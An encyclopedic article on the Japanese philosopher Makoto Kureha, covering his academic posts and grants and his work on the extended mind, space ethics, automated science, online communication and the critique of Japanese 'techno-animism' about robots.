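# Makoto Kureha (呉羽真): his career and his philosophy of mind, technology and robots

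## Education, university posts and research projects

Makoto Kureha (呉羽真) is a Japanese philosopher who works on the mind, science and technology, and the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. Kureha trained at Kyoto University, then held posts in a space research unit and a robotics laboratory, and has taught at Yamaguchi University since April 2021. Kureha's publications follow these moves fairly closely, from papers on the boundaries of the mind to the ethics of space exploration and then to robots, though Kureha never entirely dropped the earlier subjects.

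A social robot is a robot built to interact with people, for example by talking with them or keeping them company. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the experimental study of how people perceive, treat and respond to robots. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology, which researchers try to study before the technology comes into use. KAKENHI are Japan's main public grants for academic research, and the public database KAKEN records who held them and what they produced.

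### Studies and posts

Kureha received a doctorate in letters from Kyoto University in March 2014. The career summary in *ロボットと社会* ("Robots and Society"; Kureha, 2022), presented to a public policy study group, starts with that degree and omits undergraduate study. *「拡張した心」と認知の全体論* ("The Extended Mind and the Holism of Cognition"; Kureha, 2010), published well before the doctorate, addresses the extended mind thesis, the claim that a person's mind and thinking can extend into tools and surroundings outside the head. It appeared in the journal of the Kyoto Philosophical Society, which has its office in the university's graduate school of letters.

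From April 2012 to March 2015, Kureha held a postdoctoral fellowship at Rikkyo University in Tokyo. It began two years before he received his doctorate. In the Japanese humanities, people often take a post after finishing their coursework and submit the thesis later. Kureha wrote in the *2014 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* that the fellowship's purpose was to provide a philosophical foundation for the situated view of cognition, the view that having a body and living in an environment affect how a person thinks.

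Kureha next took a largely unrelated post, as a researcher at Kyoto University's Unit of Synergetic Studies for Space from fiscal 2015 to 2017 (April 2015 to March 2018). His job was to research and teach the humanities and social sciences of space, especially space ethics. KAKEN's *Kureha Makoto* page dates the post only from 2016, but the database reconstructs past posts from project records, and the earliest project on that page began in 2016. Kureha's own start date of 2015 is therefore more reliable.

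In April 2018 Kureha moved to Osaka University as a specially appointed assistant professor (特任助教), a fixed-term rank, to work on the philosophy of robots and AI. He joined the Intelligent Robotics Laboratory of Hiroshi Ishiguro, an engineer known for very humanlike androids. Engineering laboratories rarely employ philosophers. The post ended in March 2021, and most of his later work on robots goes back to those three years.

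The following month, Kureha joined Yamaguchi University's Faculty of Global and Science Studies, which combines the humanities and the sciences by design. Kureha teaches the philosophy of science and the ethics of science and technology there as a lecturer (講師), a grade below associate professor (准教授). Yamaguchi University (2026), in a guide to the faculty's researchers as of 1 October 2025, lists Kureha among eight lecturers, separately from ten associate professors, and KAKEN lists Kureha as a lecturer for fiscal 2026. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives the rank as "Associate Professor", without a date. The employer's own list should count for more than a directory, and the PhilPeople title may be a loose translation of 講師, which has no exact English equivalent.

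### Two projects on space

Kureha's work on space began in a study group. He, Iseda and colleagues set out its programme in *宇宙倫理学研究会* ("Space Ethics Study Group"), part of a volume on humanities and social science research up to 2015 in the repository of the Japanese space agency, JAXA. They defined space ethics as the study of moral problems that can arise in human dealings with space. They argued that the field was urgent because people already depend heavily on space technology, and because shortages of energy and resources, along with the danger of asteroid and comet strikes, had turned settlement beyond Earth from a dream into a practical matter. They expected existing moral systems to be poorly suited to dealing with it.

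This programme received public funding through the first KAKENHI project on Kureha's profile, which Nobutsugu Kanzaki, then at Nanzan University, led from fiscal 2016 to 2018. The Japanese title on KAKEN's *呉羽 真* page describes the project as basic research towards establishing a space ethics for humanity's advance into space. Its topics included mining, commercial use, security and the long-term survival of the species. The project involved largely the same people as before, and seven of Kureha's eight co-authors in the study group's report appear among the collaborators that KAKEN lists. One of them is the philosopher of science Tetsuji Iseda, who shares more listed outputs with Kureha than anyone else does.

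The group also did ELSI research in the strict sense. On 23 February 2018 it published a long report on future space exploration, development and use, covering crewed missions, mining, tourism and dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Kyoto University's press release for the report, *将来の宇宙活動に伴う倫理的・法的・社会的影響と課題を解明* (2018), calls it the world's first specialist and comprehensive academic study of the ELSI of space activity. The press office's claim depends heavily on its adjectives, since the study group's own earlier survey had already described books and journal issues on space ethics from abroad. The release's more modest point, that citizens needed to discuss these questions and had little scholarly work to start from, is easier to accept.

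Kureha led the second space project, a transdisciplinary study of the social impact of space science and technology and the social problems they raise. It ran from fiscal 2018 to 2022, so it began at Osaka, in the same year as the robotics post, and moved with Kureha to Yamaguchi. Kureha's work on space therefore overlapped with the work on robots. The project leaned more towards public debate than Kanzaki's had. In 2019, for instance, Kureha and four colleagues reported on a science café, an informal public discussion, on whether the romance of space gives a state reason to pay for sending people to the Moon. Kureha and Iseda also edited a book for general discussion, which came out in 2022.

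### How the Osaka post led to robot ethics

Some of the Osaka work concerned remotely operated robots. Ishiguro led a project on them for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government funder. Kureha published a paper from the project in March 2020 on whether telepresence makes human relationships poorer. Telepresence is technology that gives people the sense of being somewhere else, or of being together with someone far away. Kureha had already encountered the subject when he co-translated the philosopher Andy Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, published in Japanese in 2015.

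Kureha (2022), in *コロナの時代の愛その他の人間関係について* ("On Love and Other Human Relationships in the Time of Corona"), restates the argument using a case from Fremont, California. In March 2019 a hospital doctor there told a patient over a telepresence device that he did not have long to live, which outraged the family. Kureha attributes the outrage to the doctor's choice of medium, whereas a newspaper report blamed the device itself, which conveys nuance badly and rules out touch. In Kureha's view, the choice of a medium is itself a message about how to take what one says (a "metamessage", in the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term). On this view, a sharper picture would not have helped, because by choosing the device the doctor signalled to the family that efficiency came first, at a moment that called for visible willingness to set one's own convenience aside.

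Part of this has decent support. Kureha cites M. W. Kraus's 2017 finding that people read emotions more accurately from the voice alone than from richer channels, so more information does not always mean better communication. Kureha also uses two surveys by Robert Kraut and colleagues. In the first, from 1995 to 1997, new internet users talked less with their families and grew lonelier. In the second, about a year later, those effects had disappeared, and the social circles of a new group of users tended to grow. Kureha concludes from this reversal that the effects of a technology depend on the society around it. The metamessage account of Fremont has less support. It is a plausible reading of one case, but the slides include no experiment that tests it against the newspaper's explanation.

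The Hitachi Foundation's Kurata grant for fiscal 2021 let Kureha continue this research after leaving Osaka. The project, "Redesigning media communication", dealt with embodiment, language and environment. The pandemic had made its question pressing, because many people were saying that online conversation must be worse since it lacks a body. Kureha replies that people's bodies differ. Someone who lip-reads, for example, may follow a video call far better than a conversation in the same room with people in masks.

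Kureha took a larger step towards robot ethics in the third KAKENHI project on his profile, which Fumio Shimpo, a scholar of information law at Keio University, led from fiscal 2019 to 2023. The project belonged to a wider research area under Ishiguro, in which other teams built and tested robots and other systems that hold conversations on their own. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), describes the job of Shimpo's team as proposing legal and social norms for a society in which people live alongside such machines. The earliest output KAKEN lists for him under the project is a 2019 talk on the ethical and social problems of robots that communicate, given to an association for information network law.

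Kureha's later topics follow largely from this work. Anyone who proposes norms for robots in Japan has to ask whether Japan needs norms of its own, and Kureha opened the discussion of robots in November 2022 with this question. The philosopher David Gunkel had suggested that treating a robot as a mere tool looks right from a Western standpoint but not from that of another culture such as Japan's. Kureha's wish to find out whether this was true led to the 2021 paper against techno-animism theory, the view that praises the Japanese for seeing souls in machines. The work on apology has a similar origin. Apologising and forgiving are part of what keeps a society going, so a robot that apologises is a good test of what place robots could have in it. One of Kureha's main examples is an apology by the android Erica, taken from a 2019 paper that Ishiguro co-wrote.

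All this money came through a programme that builds robots, but the record is fairly reassuring about Kureha's independence. While still on the staff of Ishiguro's laboratory, Kureha publicly criticised techno-animism theory, which has supporters among Japanese roboticists. The criticism was friendly, however. One reason Kureha gave was that spreading a poorly supported theory would harm the robotics community in the long run. Kureha (2023), in *構築的技術哲学としてのクリティカル･ロボティクス* ("Critical Robotics as a Constructive Philosophy of Technology"), also credits the Shimpo project for critical robotics, a proposal to build robots that lead people to question accepted social values. In all, KAKEN lists four of Kureha's peer-reviewed articles on robots under the project, one from 2021 and three from 2023.

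Members of the research area also appeared at public events at the Miraikan, Japan's national museum of emerging science in Tokyo, and Kureha took part in two of them. The 2021 event, with Ishiguro and Shimpo, was about what robots are to Japanese people, the subject of Kureha's paper that year. The 2022 event had a larger panel and dealt with future technology and the rules for it.

### Work on AI in science, and the years since 2023

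In fiscal 2019, Kureha received the encouragement prize of the Kakiuchi memorial award, which recognizes work in science and technology studies. He lists the prize with a project title, as is usual for a grant. The project aimed to rethink the relation between science and society as AI enters research, from the standpoint of pragmatism, the school of philosophy that ties the meaning of ideas to their practical consequences. Kureha was then at Osaka, and the second space project and the Shimpo project were under way.

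KAKEN lists no project for Kureha after fiscal 2023, the last year of Shimpo's project, but his research has continued. The paper on robot apologies appeared online in 2023 and in an issue of the journal *AI and Society* in 2024. In its October 2025 guide, Yamaguchi University lists three current projects for Kureha without naming a funder. In one, he uses AI-driven science to examine what kind of activity science is. In another, he starts from robots and communication media to examine the nature of communication and the relation between people and technology. The third is on space development, a field in which he first took a job ten years earlier.

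## Work on the mind, space exploration and automated science

Kureha received his doctorate in 2014, in the middle of several years' work on how much the body, the surroundings and tools contribute to a person's mind. Internalists, who long held the orthodox position, say that thinking happens entirely in the head and that everything else only supplies it with material. Kureha rejected internalism throughout, but his opinion of its best-known rival, the extended mind thesis, changed. He defended an amended version of the thesis in 2010 and was arguing against it by 2014.

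### The extended mind and Dewey's alternative

The thesis comes from a 1998 article by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. According to *Extended Epistemology*, a 2018 book review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, earlier philosophers had already argued that the body plays a part in thinking, and Clark and Chalmers added objects such as notebooks and laptops. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she thought about it. If so, they should say the same of Otto, whose belief is partly stored in his notebook.

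In the 2010 paper, Kureha accepted much of Clark and Chalmers's conclusion but not their argument. They decide whether a process is cognitive (part of thinking) by the role it plays among a person's other mental processes. Kureha argued that, by this test, nothing outside the head can consistently count as cognitive. He proposed a more radical holism, in which "cognitive" describes a whole system and never its separate parts. On that view, Otto and his notebook together form a system that thinks, but nothing that happens in the notebook is itself thinking. Kureha could therefore keep the claim that the unit of mind is larger than the individual.

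By the end of the Rikkyo fellowship, Kureha thought that socially distributed cognition served this claim better than Clark's position. He compares the two in the annual report for fiscal 2014. On both views, thinking can spread through the surroundings, but for Clark it belongs to an individual who has incorporated some tools, while on the social view it belongs to a system made up of a group of people. The usual example is navigation on a large ship, where one sailor takes a bearing, another plots it on a chart, and nobody works out the ship's position alone. Kureha argued that the social view gives cognitive science the better method.

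Kureha made his full case against the extended mind in "The Unbounded and Social Mind" (2016), a paper on the American pragmatist John Dewey. He first objects that the thesis, despite its supporters' promises, does not make the mind less mysterious. Extending Otto's mind from his skull to his notebook, for example, does not explain what makes anything, whether neurons or ink, part of a mind.

Kureha also denies that the thesis helps anyone understand cognition. A psychologist who wants to know how Otto finds the museum has to study how he writes, searches and reads. The findings will be the same whether the psychologist calls the notebook a part of Otto's mind or a tool.

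Kureha's most distinctive objection is that the extended mind thesis leads to an extreme individualism. Although the thesis sounds like an attack on the idea of the isolated thinker, it treats things in the shared world as parts of one person's mind. The individual gets bigger but still owns all the thinking. Kureha holds that internalists and extended mind theorists share the dogma that thinking belongs to the individual, and disagree only about how far the individual extends.

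Kureha finds a solution in Dewey, who thought of mind as something that living creatures do in their dealings with their surroundings, and that communication makes possible. If mind is such an activity, it has no boundary to extend, so Kureha calls it "unbounded" rather than "extended". Extended mind theorists often claim Dewey as a forerunner, and the philosopher Joshua Skorburg regards the kinship between pragmatism and the newer theories of embodied and extended mind as too well established to need another paper arguing that the pragmatists anticipated them. Kureha, however, accepts that Dewey opposed internalism but denies that he held the extended mind thesis.

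Dewey's view clearly escapes the charge of individualism, since it does not treat the mind as an enlarged individual. It does somewhat better than its rival on the mystery of the mind, because it does not have to explain how something inside the head extends beyond it. But a plant turning towards the light is also dealing with its surroundings, and a Deweyan still has to explain why that is not thinking. The view is weakest on the understanding of cognition, because refusing to draw a line around the mind gives psychologists no obvious place to start. Kureha had criticised the extended mind thesis for much the same lack of help. His best answer is probably the social method he had backed in 2014, which researchers can and do use, though they could adopt it without taking any view on Dewey.

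Ongaro, Hardman and Deschenaux (2024), later defenders of the extended mind, argue in *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* that if the mind extends to artefacts when someone does an individual task, it extends to other people when several of them do a task together. So the thesis need not be limited to individuals and their artefacts. Kureha's objection would still hold if the other people became parts of one person's mind, which is a stranger idea than Otto's notebook being part of his. If the mind belongs to the group instead, the objection fails, but then the thesis differs little from the social view that Kureha prefers.

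*Overcoming Deadlock* (2019) defends the thesis on scientific and ethical grounds against the "embedded" view, on which tools help a mind without being part of it. The ethical grounds matter because Kureha's first two objections do not address them. If stealing Otto's notebook wrongs him in a way that stealing his umbrella does not, the thesis may be worth accepting even if psychologists learn nothing from it.

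### Phenomenology and the sciences of the mind

In his early work, Kureha also criticized the view, held by Alva Noë, Evan Thompson and other "enactivists", that conscious perception itself extends into the environment. He proposed a pragmatist view on which perceiving is an interaction with the environment but is not purely conscious. He also reconstructed the pragmatist William James's account of consciousness as a challenge to assumptions that the main current theories share.

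Disputes of this sort are hard to settle, because each side can insist that its own description of experience is right. Kureha addresses this problem in *On the autonomy of phenomenology* (2019). Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. One of its methods, the method of contrast, compares two experiences that differ in the disputed respect and asks what best explains the difference. For example, a person might compare hearing a French sentence before and after learning the language. The sounds are the same, so if the experience differs, perhaps understanding has a feel of its own. Kureha thinks the method can create a presumption in favour of one description, and so allow discussion in place of "shouting and foot stomping".

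The method sometimes fails, and Søren Overgaard and others have proposed turning to scientific evidence when it does. That means giving up what Kureha calls purism, the idea that phenomenology is independent of the empirical sciences. Kureha argues that phenomenology gains from giving up purism and exchanging findings with cognitive science, but that it keeps a certain autonomy, which supporters of a "naturalised" phenomenology underrate. One good reason for some such qualification is that a brain scan can count as evidence about an experience only if someone has already described the experience, which the scan cannot do.

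### Space ethics and the risk of extinction

Kureha co-edited *宇宙倫理学* ("Space Ethics", 2018) with Iseda and Kanzaki, and *宇宙開発をみんなで議論しよう* (roughly "Let's All Discuss Space Development", 2022) with Iseda. KAKEN also lists his 2017 article in the magazine *Gendai Shisō* on the risk of human extinction and the move into space, subtitled as an introduction to space ethics.

People who favour settlement often appeal to that risk. They argue that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the people then alive, because it would also end everything that later generations might have done. As long as all humans live on one planet, a single event such as a large asteroid strike could kill them all, but a settlement elsewhere would survive it. They conclude that humanity has a strong reason, and perhaps a duty, to settle space.

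The step about survival is the easiest to attack. A settlement protects the species only if it can carry on without supplies from Earth, and such a settlement is much harder to build than a base on the Moon. Settlers could also bring some dangers with them, such as war. Finding dangerous asteroids early and deflecting them would be far cheaper than building a settlement.

The moral step raises a deeper difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe anything to people who will never exist. If extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, the difference must lie in the loss of those people. This makes the argument a natural starting point in space ethics for Kureha, whose study group had expected existing moral systems to be poorly suited to space settlement.

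Much of his other work on space concerned the value of science. In 2017 he and three colleagues held a workshop on the plan to build a thirty-metre telescope on Mauna Kea, a mountain that many Native Hawaiians hold sacred. They used the case to ask what science is worth and what place it should have in society. In 2018 he gave a talk on space exploration and the value of science, and in 2023 another on the ethics of talking about dreams, with space as the main example.

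### Automated science

"Implications of Automating Science" also concerns the value of science. It came out in January 2023 in the collection *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*. Morioka (2023) explains there that the pandemic and other problems delayed publication and that the contributors had finished their papers in spring 2020, so Kureha wrote his more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

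His model case is Adam, a "robot scientist" that computer scientist Ross King's group built. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast, worked out what followed from them, ran the experiments and found genes for an enzyme that yeast needs to grow. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories wanted to go much further and build a system whose discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize.

King and colleagues regard automation as unavoidable, since people can no longer analyse all the data that modern instruments produce. They also promise that it will free scientists for creative work. Kureha takes this promise seriously, because graduate students and postdocs spend long hours on dull laboratory chores such as cleaning pipettes. He also sees an intellectual benefit, since a science made by machines would give philosophers a second example of science. With only the human example, they cannot tell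 which features of science are essential, just as biologists cannot tell which features of life are essential because all the life they know comes from one lineage.

The paper's main question is whether machines can take over the creative part. Kureha uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the capacity to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. The classic objection, from Ada Lovelace, is that a machine does only what its programmer tells it to do. Alan Turing replied that human originality may likewise develop from what people were taught. Kureha thinks a revised objection holds for the time being: creativity requires the freedom to set one's own goals, which AI systems lacked at the time. But he sets this aside because laboratories want performance, and a system without that freedom might still perform as well as a creative person.

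Boden distinguishes three ways of reaching a surprising idea, and Kureha finds an obstacle to automating each of them.

- **Combining familiar ideas.** Darwin joined Malthus's thoughts on overpopulation to what he knew of selective breeding. A computer can combine ideas endlessly, but most of the results are worthless, and the valuable combinations have to be both unexpected and relevant. Analogy might be how people find them. However, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar watched several laboratories at work and found that scientists rarely drew analogies from distant fields.
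- **Searching a known space of possible answers.** Computers do this better than people. But Charles Goodyear found out how to vulcanise rubber by mixing it with one substance after another for years, and Kureha doubts that such a discovery, important as it was, is creative in the way that Newton's and Darwin's were.
- **Changing the space itself.** Kepler did so when he gave up the assumption that planets move in circles. A machine could do the same by dropping a constraint, provided that someone has stated the constraints. In most scientific problems nobody can state them exactly.

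The second of these obstacles also counts against Kitano's plan to have machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible. Kureha rejects the suggestion that this would be a non-human kind of creativity, arguing that a procedure that is uncreative when people carry it out cannot become creative because a machine does. This is a good reply to the charge of prejudice against machines, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a large enough search may find ideas that no human search would have found, and Kureha himself judges creativity by how surprising the result is.

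Kureha sees no sound reason to think that AI could never make creative discoveries. In 2020 he judged the prospects poor, but only "at present", because nobody fully understood how people make such discoveries. He therefore wanted more research on human creativity and, in the meantime, organisations in which AI systems and scientists work together.

Even uncreative machines would raise problems about credit and knowledge. If a machine works without human intervention, it is unclear who did the research, and so who deserves the credit or bears the responsibility. A system may also produce results that its users cannot understand, and Kureha asks whether these count as scientific knowledge. He does not try to answer either question.

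Kureha argues that even if machines never become creative, creative work may come to matter less. Governments fund research largely because they want useful results, so if automated science produces more of them, the money may go there and many researchers may lose their jobs. He also doesn't expect the drudgery to disappear, since automated systems need maintenance and past automation has often created dull jobs of its own. The argument about funding seems to me the strongest part of the paper, because it assumes only that funders care more about output than about how scientists get it.

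Kureha's last worry is that automation will damage science as a part of human culture, in which people use their own ingenuity to understand the world. He compares automation with the arrival of "big science", the expensive projects with large teams and giant machines that followed the Manhattan Project. The physicist Alvin Weinberg feared in 1961 that scientists would spend money instead of thinking, but he accepted that big science was there to stay and asked only that it not crowd out little science. Kureha wants the same protection for "Humanity's Science". This means deciding how to divide funds between automated and traditional research, how to protect researchers' employment and what to teach science students. He wants citizens as well as scientists to take part in those decisions.

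### The face-to-face "myth"

Kureha returned to the body and its tools in his June 2022 talk on communication media. He uses the term "face-to-face myth" (対面神話) for the pandemic-era belief that online conversation is worse because it lacks a body. The primatologist Juichi Yamagiwa, for example, argued that people cannot live without the closed spaces, crowds and close contact that health officials were telling them to avoid.

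One of Kureha's arguments is that if communication needed the body and online contact lacked it, social distancing would have made society fall apart, which it did not. This proves little, since a society can hold together while its members are miserable. Kureha himself cites a 2020 survey by the software company Oracle in which 78% of employees in eleven countries reported worse mental health. But only 14% mentioned loneliness, while 38% mentioned greater stress, so the survey does not show that not meeting in person was the main problem.

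He has a better argument, which rests on three claims about embodiment, the part that the body plays in thinking and communicating. Embodiment changes with circumstances, especially with the technology at hand. It accompanies every kind of human thinking, so the body still plays a part when people are online. And it differs from person to person in ways that nobody can rank. The argument depends mostly on this third claim. A video call may involve the body in some way and still not be as good as a visit, but if people's bodies differ, no single form of contact can be best for everyone. For example, someone who finds eye contact difficult may well prefer the call.

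Kureha does not conclude that online contact is always as good. He cites a 2018 review by Adam Waytz and Kurt Gray, who found that online contact makes people more sociable when it adds to deep relationships they already have in person, or when they have no chance of such relationships offline. It makes them less sociable when it replaces deep contact with something shallower. For Kureha, the right choice depends on which other means are available, what the conversation is for, how the speakers are related and what their society is used to. He tests this on a short story by Ken Liu about a man in America who cares for his dying mother abroad through a remote-controlled machine and feels guilty. Kureha suggests that the man feels guilty because he could go and does not, and that using the machine might not trouble him if he had no way of travelling.

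Kureha also suspects that the people who prefer to meet in person are mostly those in the majority or of high status. In a meeting room they can use seating, tone of voice and posture to dominate, and a video call removes some of these means. He presents this as a hypothesis, with some support from psychologists' findings that relations of dominance weaken in video meetings.

Kureha cites Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, which he helped translate, to support the claim that embodiment changes with technology. He keeps Clark's idea that people and their tools adapt to each other, though he had rejected Clark's account of whose mind the tools belong to. In the talk, he also treats a technology as a material object together with its social and cultural setting, much as he had treated thinking as a group activity in his early work on distributed cognition. He adds that all human communication,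 including speech, is artificial, and that people can therefore redesign its customs as well as its devices.

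## The case against a special Japanese bond with robots

David Gunkel was criticizing the robotics principles of Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) when he suggested that Japan does not share the Western view of robots as mere tools. The principles describe a robot as only a tool, if a very special one, and make people responsible for whatever it does. In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel warned that it is ethnocentric to treat this view as a universal truth. His example was the city of Nanto, which in 2011 entered Paro, a robot seal, in the family register. Kureha adds the example of the funerals that people in Japan have held for Sony's robot dog Aibo.

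A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Gunkel takes a relational approach, on which this status depends on how people relate to the being and not on its inner properties. Inohara (2022) notes in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots") that this approach lets philosophers avoid an unpromising search for facts about robot consciousness. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and, as Tachibana (2023) explains in *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点* (on granting moral status to non-human things through relations), asks how people can and should respond to a sociable machine.

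Anyone who accepts this approach has a special reason to care about Japanese customs, since those customs could affect what people owe to robots. In the paper, Kureha tests whether Japan is in fact different, but he does not discuss this approach.

### The theory and its three claims

Techno-animism is the attitude of seeing a soul in artefacts, including robots, and seeking a friendly relation with them. Kureha traces the word to a 1983 essay by the anthropologist Takuji Okuno, and the idea at least as far back as a 1973 lecture by Tadao Umesao in Kyoto. Umesao said that animism was still alive in Japan, and that as cities replaced the countryside, the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools. He cited New Year customs such as hanging straw decorations on cars and offering rice cakes to the television. Roboticists later adopted the idea. Kohei Ogawa, who designed an android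 that preaches in a temple, told the BBC that Japanese people can see a god in any object.

Kureha finds three claims in techno-animism theory, the view that praises this attitude:

- Japanese people, unlike Westerners, see souls in artefacts and are friendly towards them.
- This difference comes from traditional, and especially religious, views of nature and animals, which in Japan favoured harmony.
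- The Japanese attitude is better suited than the Western one to a society that people share with robots.

Kureha distinguishes seeing a soul in a thing from being friendly to it, which the theory's supporters usually treat as one attitude. A person who hits a television because the picture is bad treats it rather like a living thing, but not kindly. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls (*tsukumogami*) may curse people. Nomura and colleagues found in 2016 that children who abused a robot often did so despite seeing it as humanlike, out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to.

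### What the surveys show

The evidence partly supports the theory's claim about souls. People in general react to some artefacts as if they were alive. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers saw moving geometric shapes as living things. But Kureha points out that such reactions are mostly automatic, and that nobody tries to feed a shape on a screen. He does find signs that Japanese people differ from others in the considered opinions they give when asked.

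In a 1999 comparison of Japan with Britain and Ireland, Japanese respondents were more likely to say that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. Yūko Takahashi (髙橋優子), later Kureha's main critic, asked veterinary students in Japan and the United States whether a soul can dwell in a thing, and the Japanese students said yes significantly more often. Kureha concedes that these findings give the claim about souls some empirical support. The support is modest because neither question was about robots, and people who believe that a soul can dwell in some things may not believe it of robots.

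Survey evidence counts against the theory's claim that the Japanese are especially friendly towards robots. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, used an online questionnaire to compare attitudes to robots in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The Japanese were less positive than their reputation suggested, and the Americans were the most positive. Japanese participants worried about what robots might do to society and about the emotional side of dealing with them. This may be because they saw more of robots, in life and in the media, and so knew their shortcomings better.

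In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared attitudes to robots among staff at a Japanese and an American university. In a questionnaire, the Japanese staff were more favourable to robots. The staff also took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair words or pictures, to detect attitudes they might not report. This test showed no difference between the countries, and both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. Kureha suggests that Japanese people may feel more social pressure to appear fond of robots. He does not put much weight on this, because university staff are a poor sample of a nation and psychologists have questioned the test's validity.

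In 2014 Kerstin Haring and colleagues compared what Japanese and European university students assumed and felt about robots, and found the two groups about equally positive. The Japanese students did like humanoid robots more, and a 2015 comparison of Japan with Britain had a similar result. Kureha allows that Christianity may make some Europeans dislike humanlike machines. But techno-animism theory predicts friendliness to artefacts of every shape, so a preference for one shape is weak evidence for it. In a 2017 survey, by contrast, Americans reported more comfort with humanoids than the Japanese did.

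More recent work has not established the claim either. In two experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants, the Japanese reported a warmer attitude to robots, but there was again no evidence of a difference on the implicit measure. *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024) compared Austria with Japan and did not confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country, though it did find a cultural difference in how people saw robots in service roles.

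The result seems to depend a good deal on which country researchers compare Japan with. The Japanese have been less warm towards robots than Americans, about as warm as a mixed group of Europeans, and warmer than the Dutch, at least in what they say. This variation is a problem for a theory that contrasts Japan with "the West" as a whole. Kureha slightly overstated his case in a December 2022 talk when he said that the claim about friendliness had no backing, since questionnaires have sometimes supported it. His more careful verdict in the 2021 paper, that the claim lacks sufficient support, still looks right.

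### The supposed harmony with nature

Even if Japanese people today are not especially friendly to robots, a supporter of the idea could reply that the friendliness belongs to an older tradition that Japan could revive. Okuno writes that people in East Asia once talked with the animals, plants and insects around them, and that young people now relate to cars, phones and robots in the same way. Kureha considers this a version of what the philosopher Masahiro Morioka calls "eco-nationalism", the belief that spreading one's own national culture will solve environmental problems.

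Morioka had already pointed out that European and American writers have recommended harmony with nature for two hundred years. After modernisation, Japan damaged its environment more severely than Western countries did. Surveys do not show the expected contrast either. In a 2015 study, Koreans tended to see nature as a partner to live with and Chinese respondents as a resource, while the Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see it as scenery. Kureha later added that in the 1999 comparison with Britain and Ireland, more than 70% of respondents, whatever their nationality or religion, agreed that humans, animals and plants are all fellow beings.

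Historians have raised stronger objections to the idea. The scholar of religion Ikuo Nakamura argues that memorial services for whales, which supporters of the harmony story often cite, came from awe and fear rather than kindness. The historian Hōjō writes that the countryside was largely treeless for long periods, especially from the late sixteenth century into the Edo period. Hōjō argues that people forgot this after the large cedar plantings and rural depopulation that followed the Second World War, and came to imagine a traditional landscape of green hills. Conrad Totman found that Japan twice came close to ruining its forests before it industrialised. It recovered from the second crisis because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees for practical reasons.

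Kureha concludes that the Japanese created this image of themselves, and that government, industry and universities had an interest in promoting it. Sabanovic (2014) reports that critical studies of Japanese robotics similarly trace the presentation of robots as part of local culture to continuing efforts by the government and others.

The history is evidence against a tradition of harmony, but it does not show that the habit of seeing souls in things is recent or imported. Kureha notes that stories of tools with souls go back at least to the Muromachi period (roughly the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries). These stories make it quite plausible that this part of techno-animism is native to Japan, but they don't do the same for the friendliness. He accepts in a note that nobody knows how the Japanese tendency to attribute souls to things arose, and suggests that historians and anthropologists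 study the question.

### Would techno-animism help?

Kureha separately considers whether Japan would do well to adopt techno-animism even if the factual claims about it are wrong. Okuno hoped that it would help with terrorism, war, environmental destruction and an excessive concern for efficiency, all of which he blamed on a gap between people and machines. Kureha replies that this treats very different problems as one, and that growing fond of a weapon is unlikely to prevent a war.

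It is more plausible that people who see robots as companions will accept them more readily. Japanese factory workers gave names to industrial robots in the 1980s, and the robots met little resistance. But many of those workers had jobs for life. If job security was the reason they did not fear the robots, naming robots will do little to make workers without that security accept them. Kureha also doubts that techno-animism would protect robots from violence such as the attack on hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot found in Philadelphia in 2015 with its head and arms torn off. The children in Nomura's study abused a robot even though they saw it as humanlike.

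Praise for a "Japanese" attitude to robots can also hide problems with robotics in Japan. Kureha takes several examples from the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, including gender stereotypes in robot design and Paro's family register, which names its Japanese developer as its father. Foreigners cannot have a register unless they naturalise, even after decades in Japan. Robertson links the policy of introducing familiar robots to a reluctance to admit immigrants, so a welcoming attitude to robots might worsen the labour shortage as well as ease it.

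Three further worries apply in any country, because they arise whenever people treat robots as living things. One comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considers it deceptive to build robots that seem to care about their users but do not. Kureha doubts that most users are deceived. Many people who behave as if a robot had a mind say when asked that it has none, so they are probably playing along, as they would with a film. He makes an exception for people who may really believe that a robot has a mind, such as children and people with dementia, and wants parents and carers to look out for them.

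The psychologist Sherry Turkle fears that people who get used to undemanding conversation with machines will neglect each other, become lonelier and lose some of their capacity for empathy. Kureha objects that Turkle relies on interviews and that there is not yet enough evidence of serious harm. There are also reports of benefits, for instance to people with dementia and autistic children. In a 2024 article he cites a study of a care home where residents interacted more with each other after Paro arrived. He accepts that much depends on how people use a robot, and that using one as a substitute for human company is undesirable.

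The EPSRC principles also warn that attachment can be exploited. A manufacturer could tell an owner who loves a robot that the robot has needs, and charge for meeting them. Kureha expresses no comparable doubts about this danger. It is probably the most serious of the three dangers, because it does not require anyone to hold a false belief. An owner may know that a robot dog feels nothing and still pay to keep it "happy".

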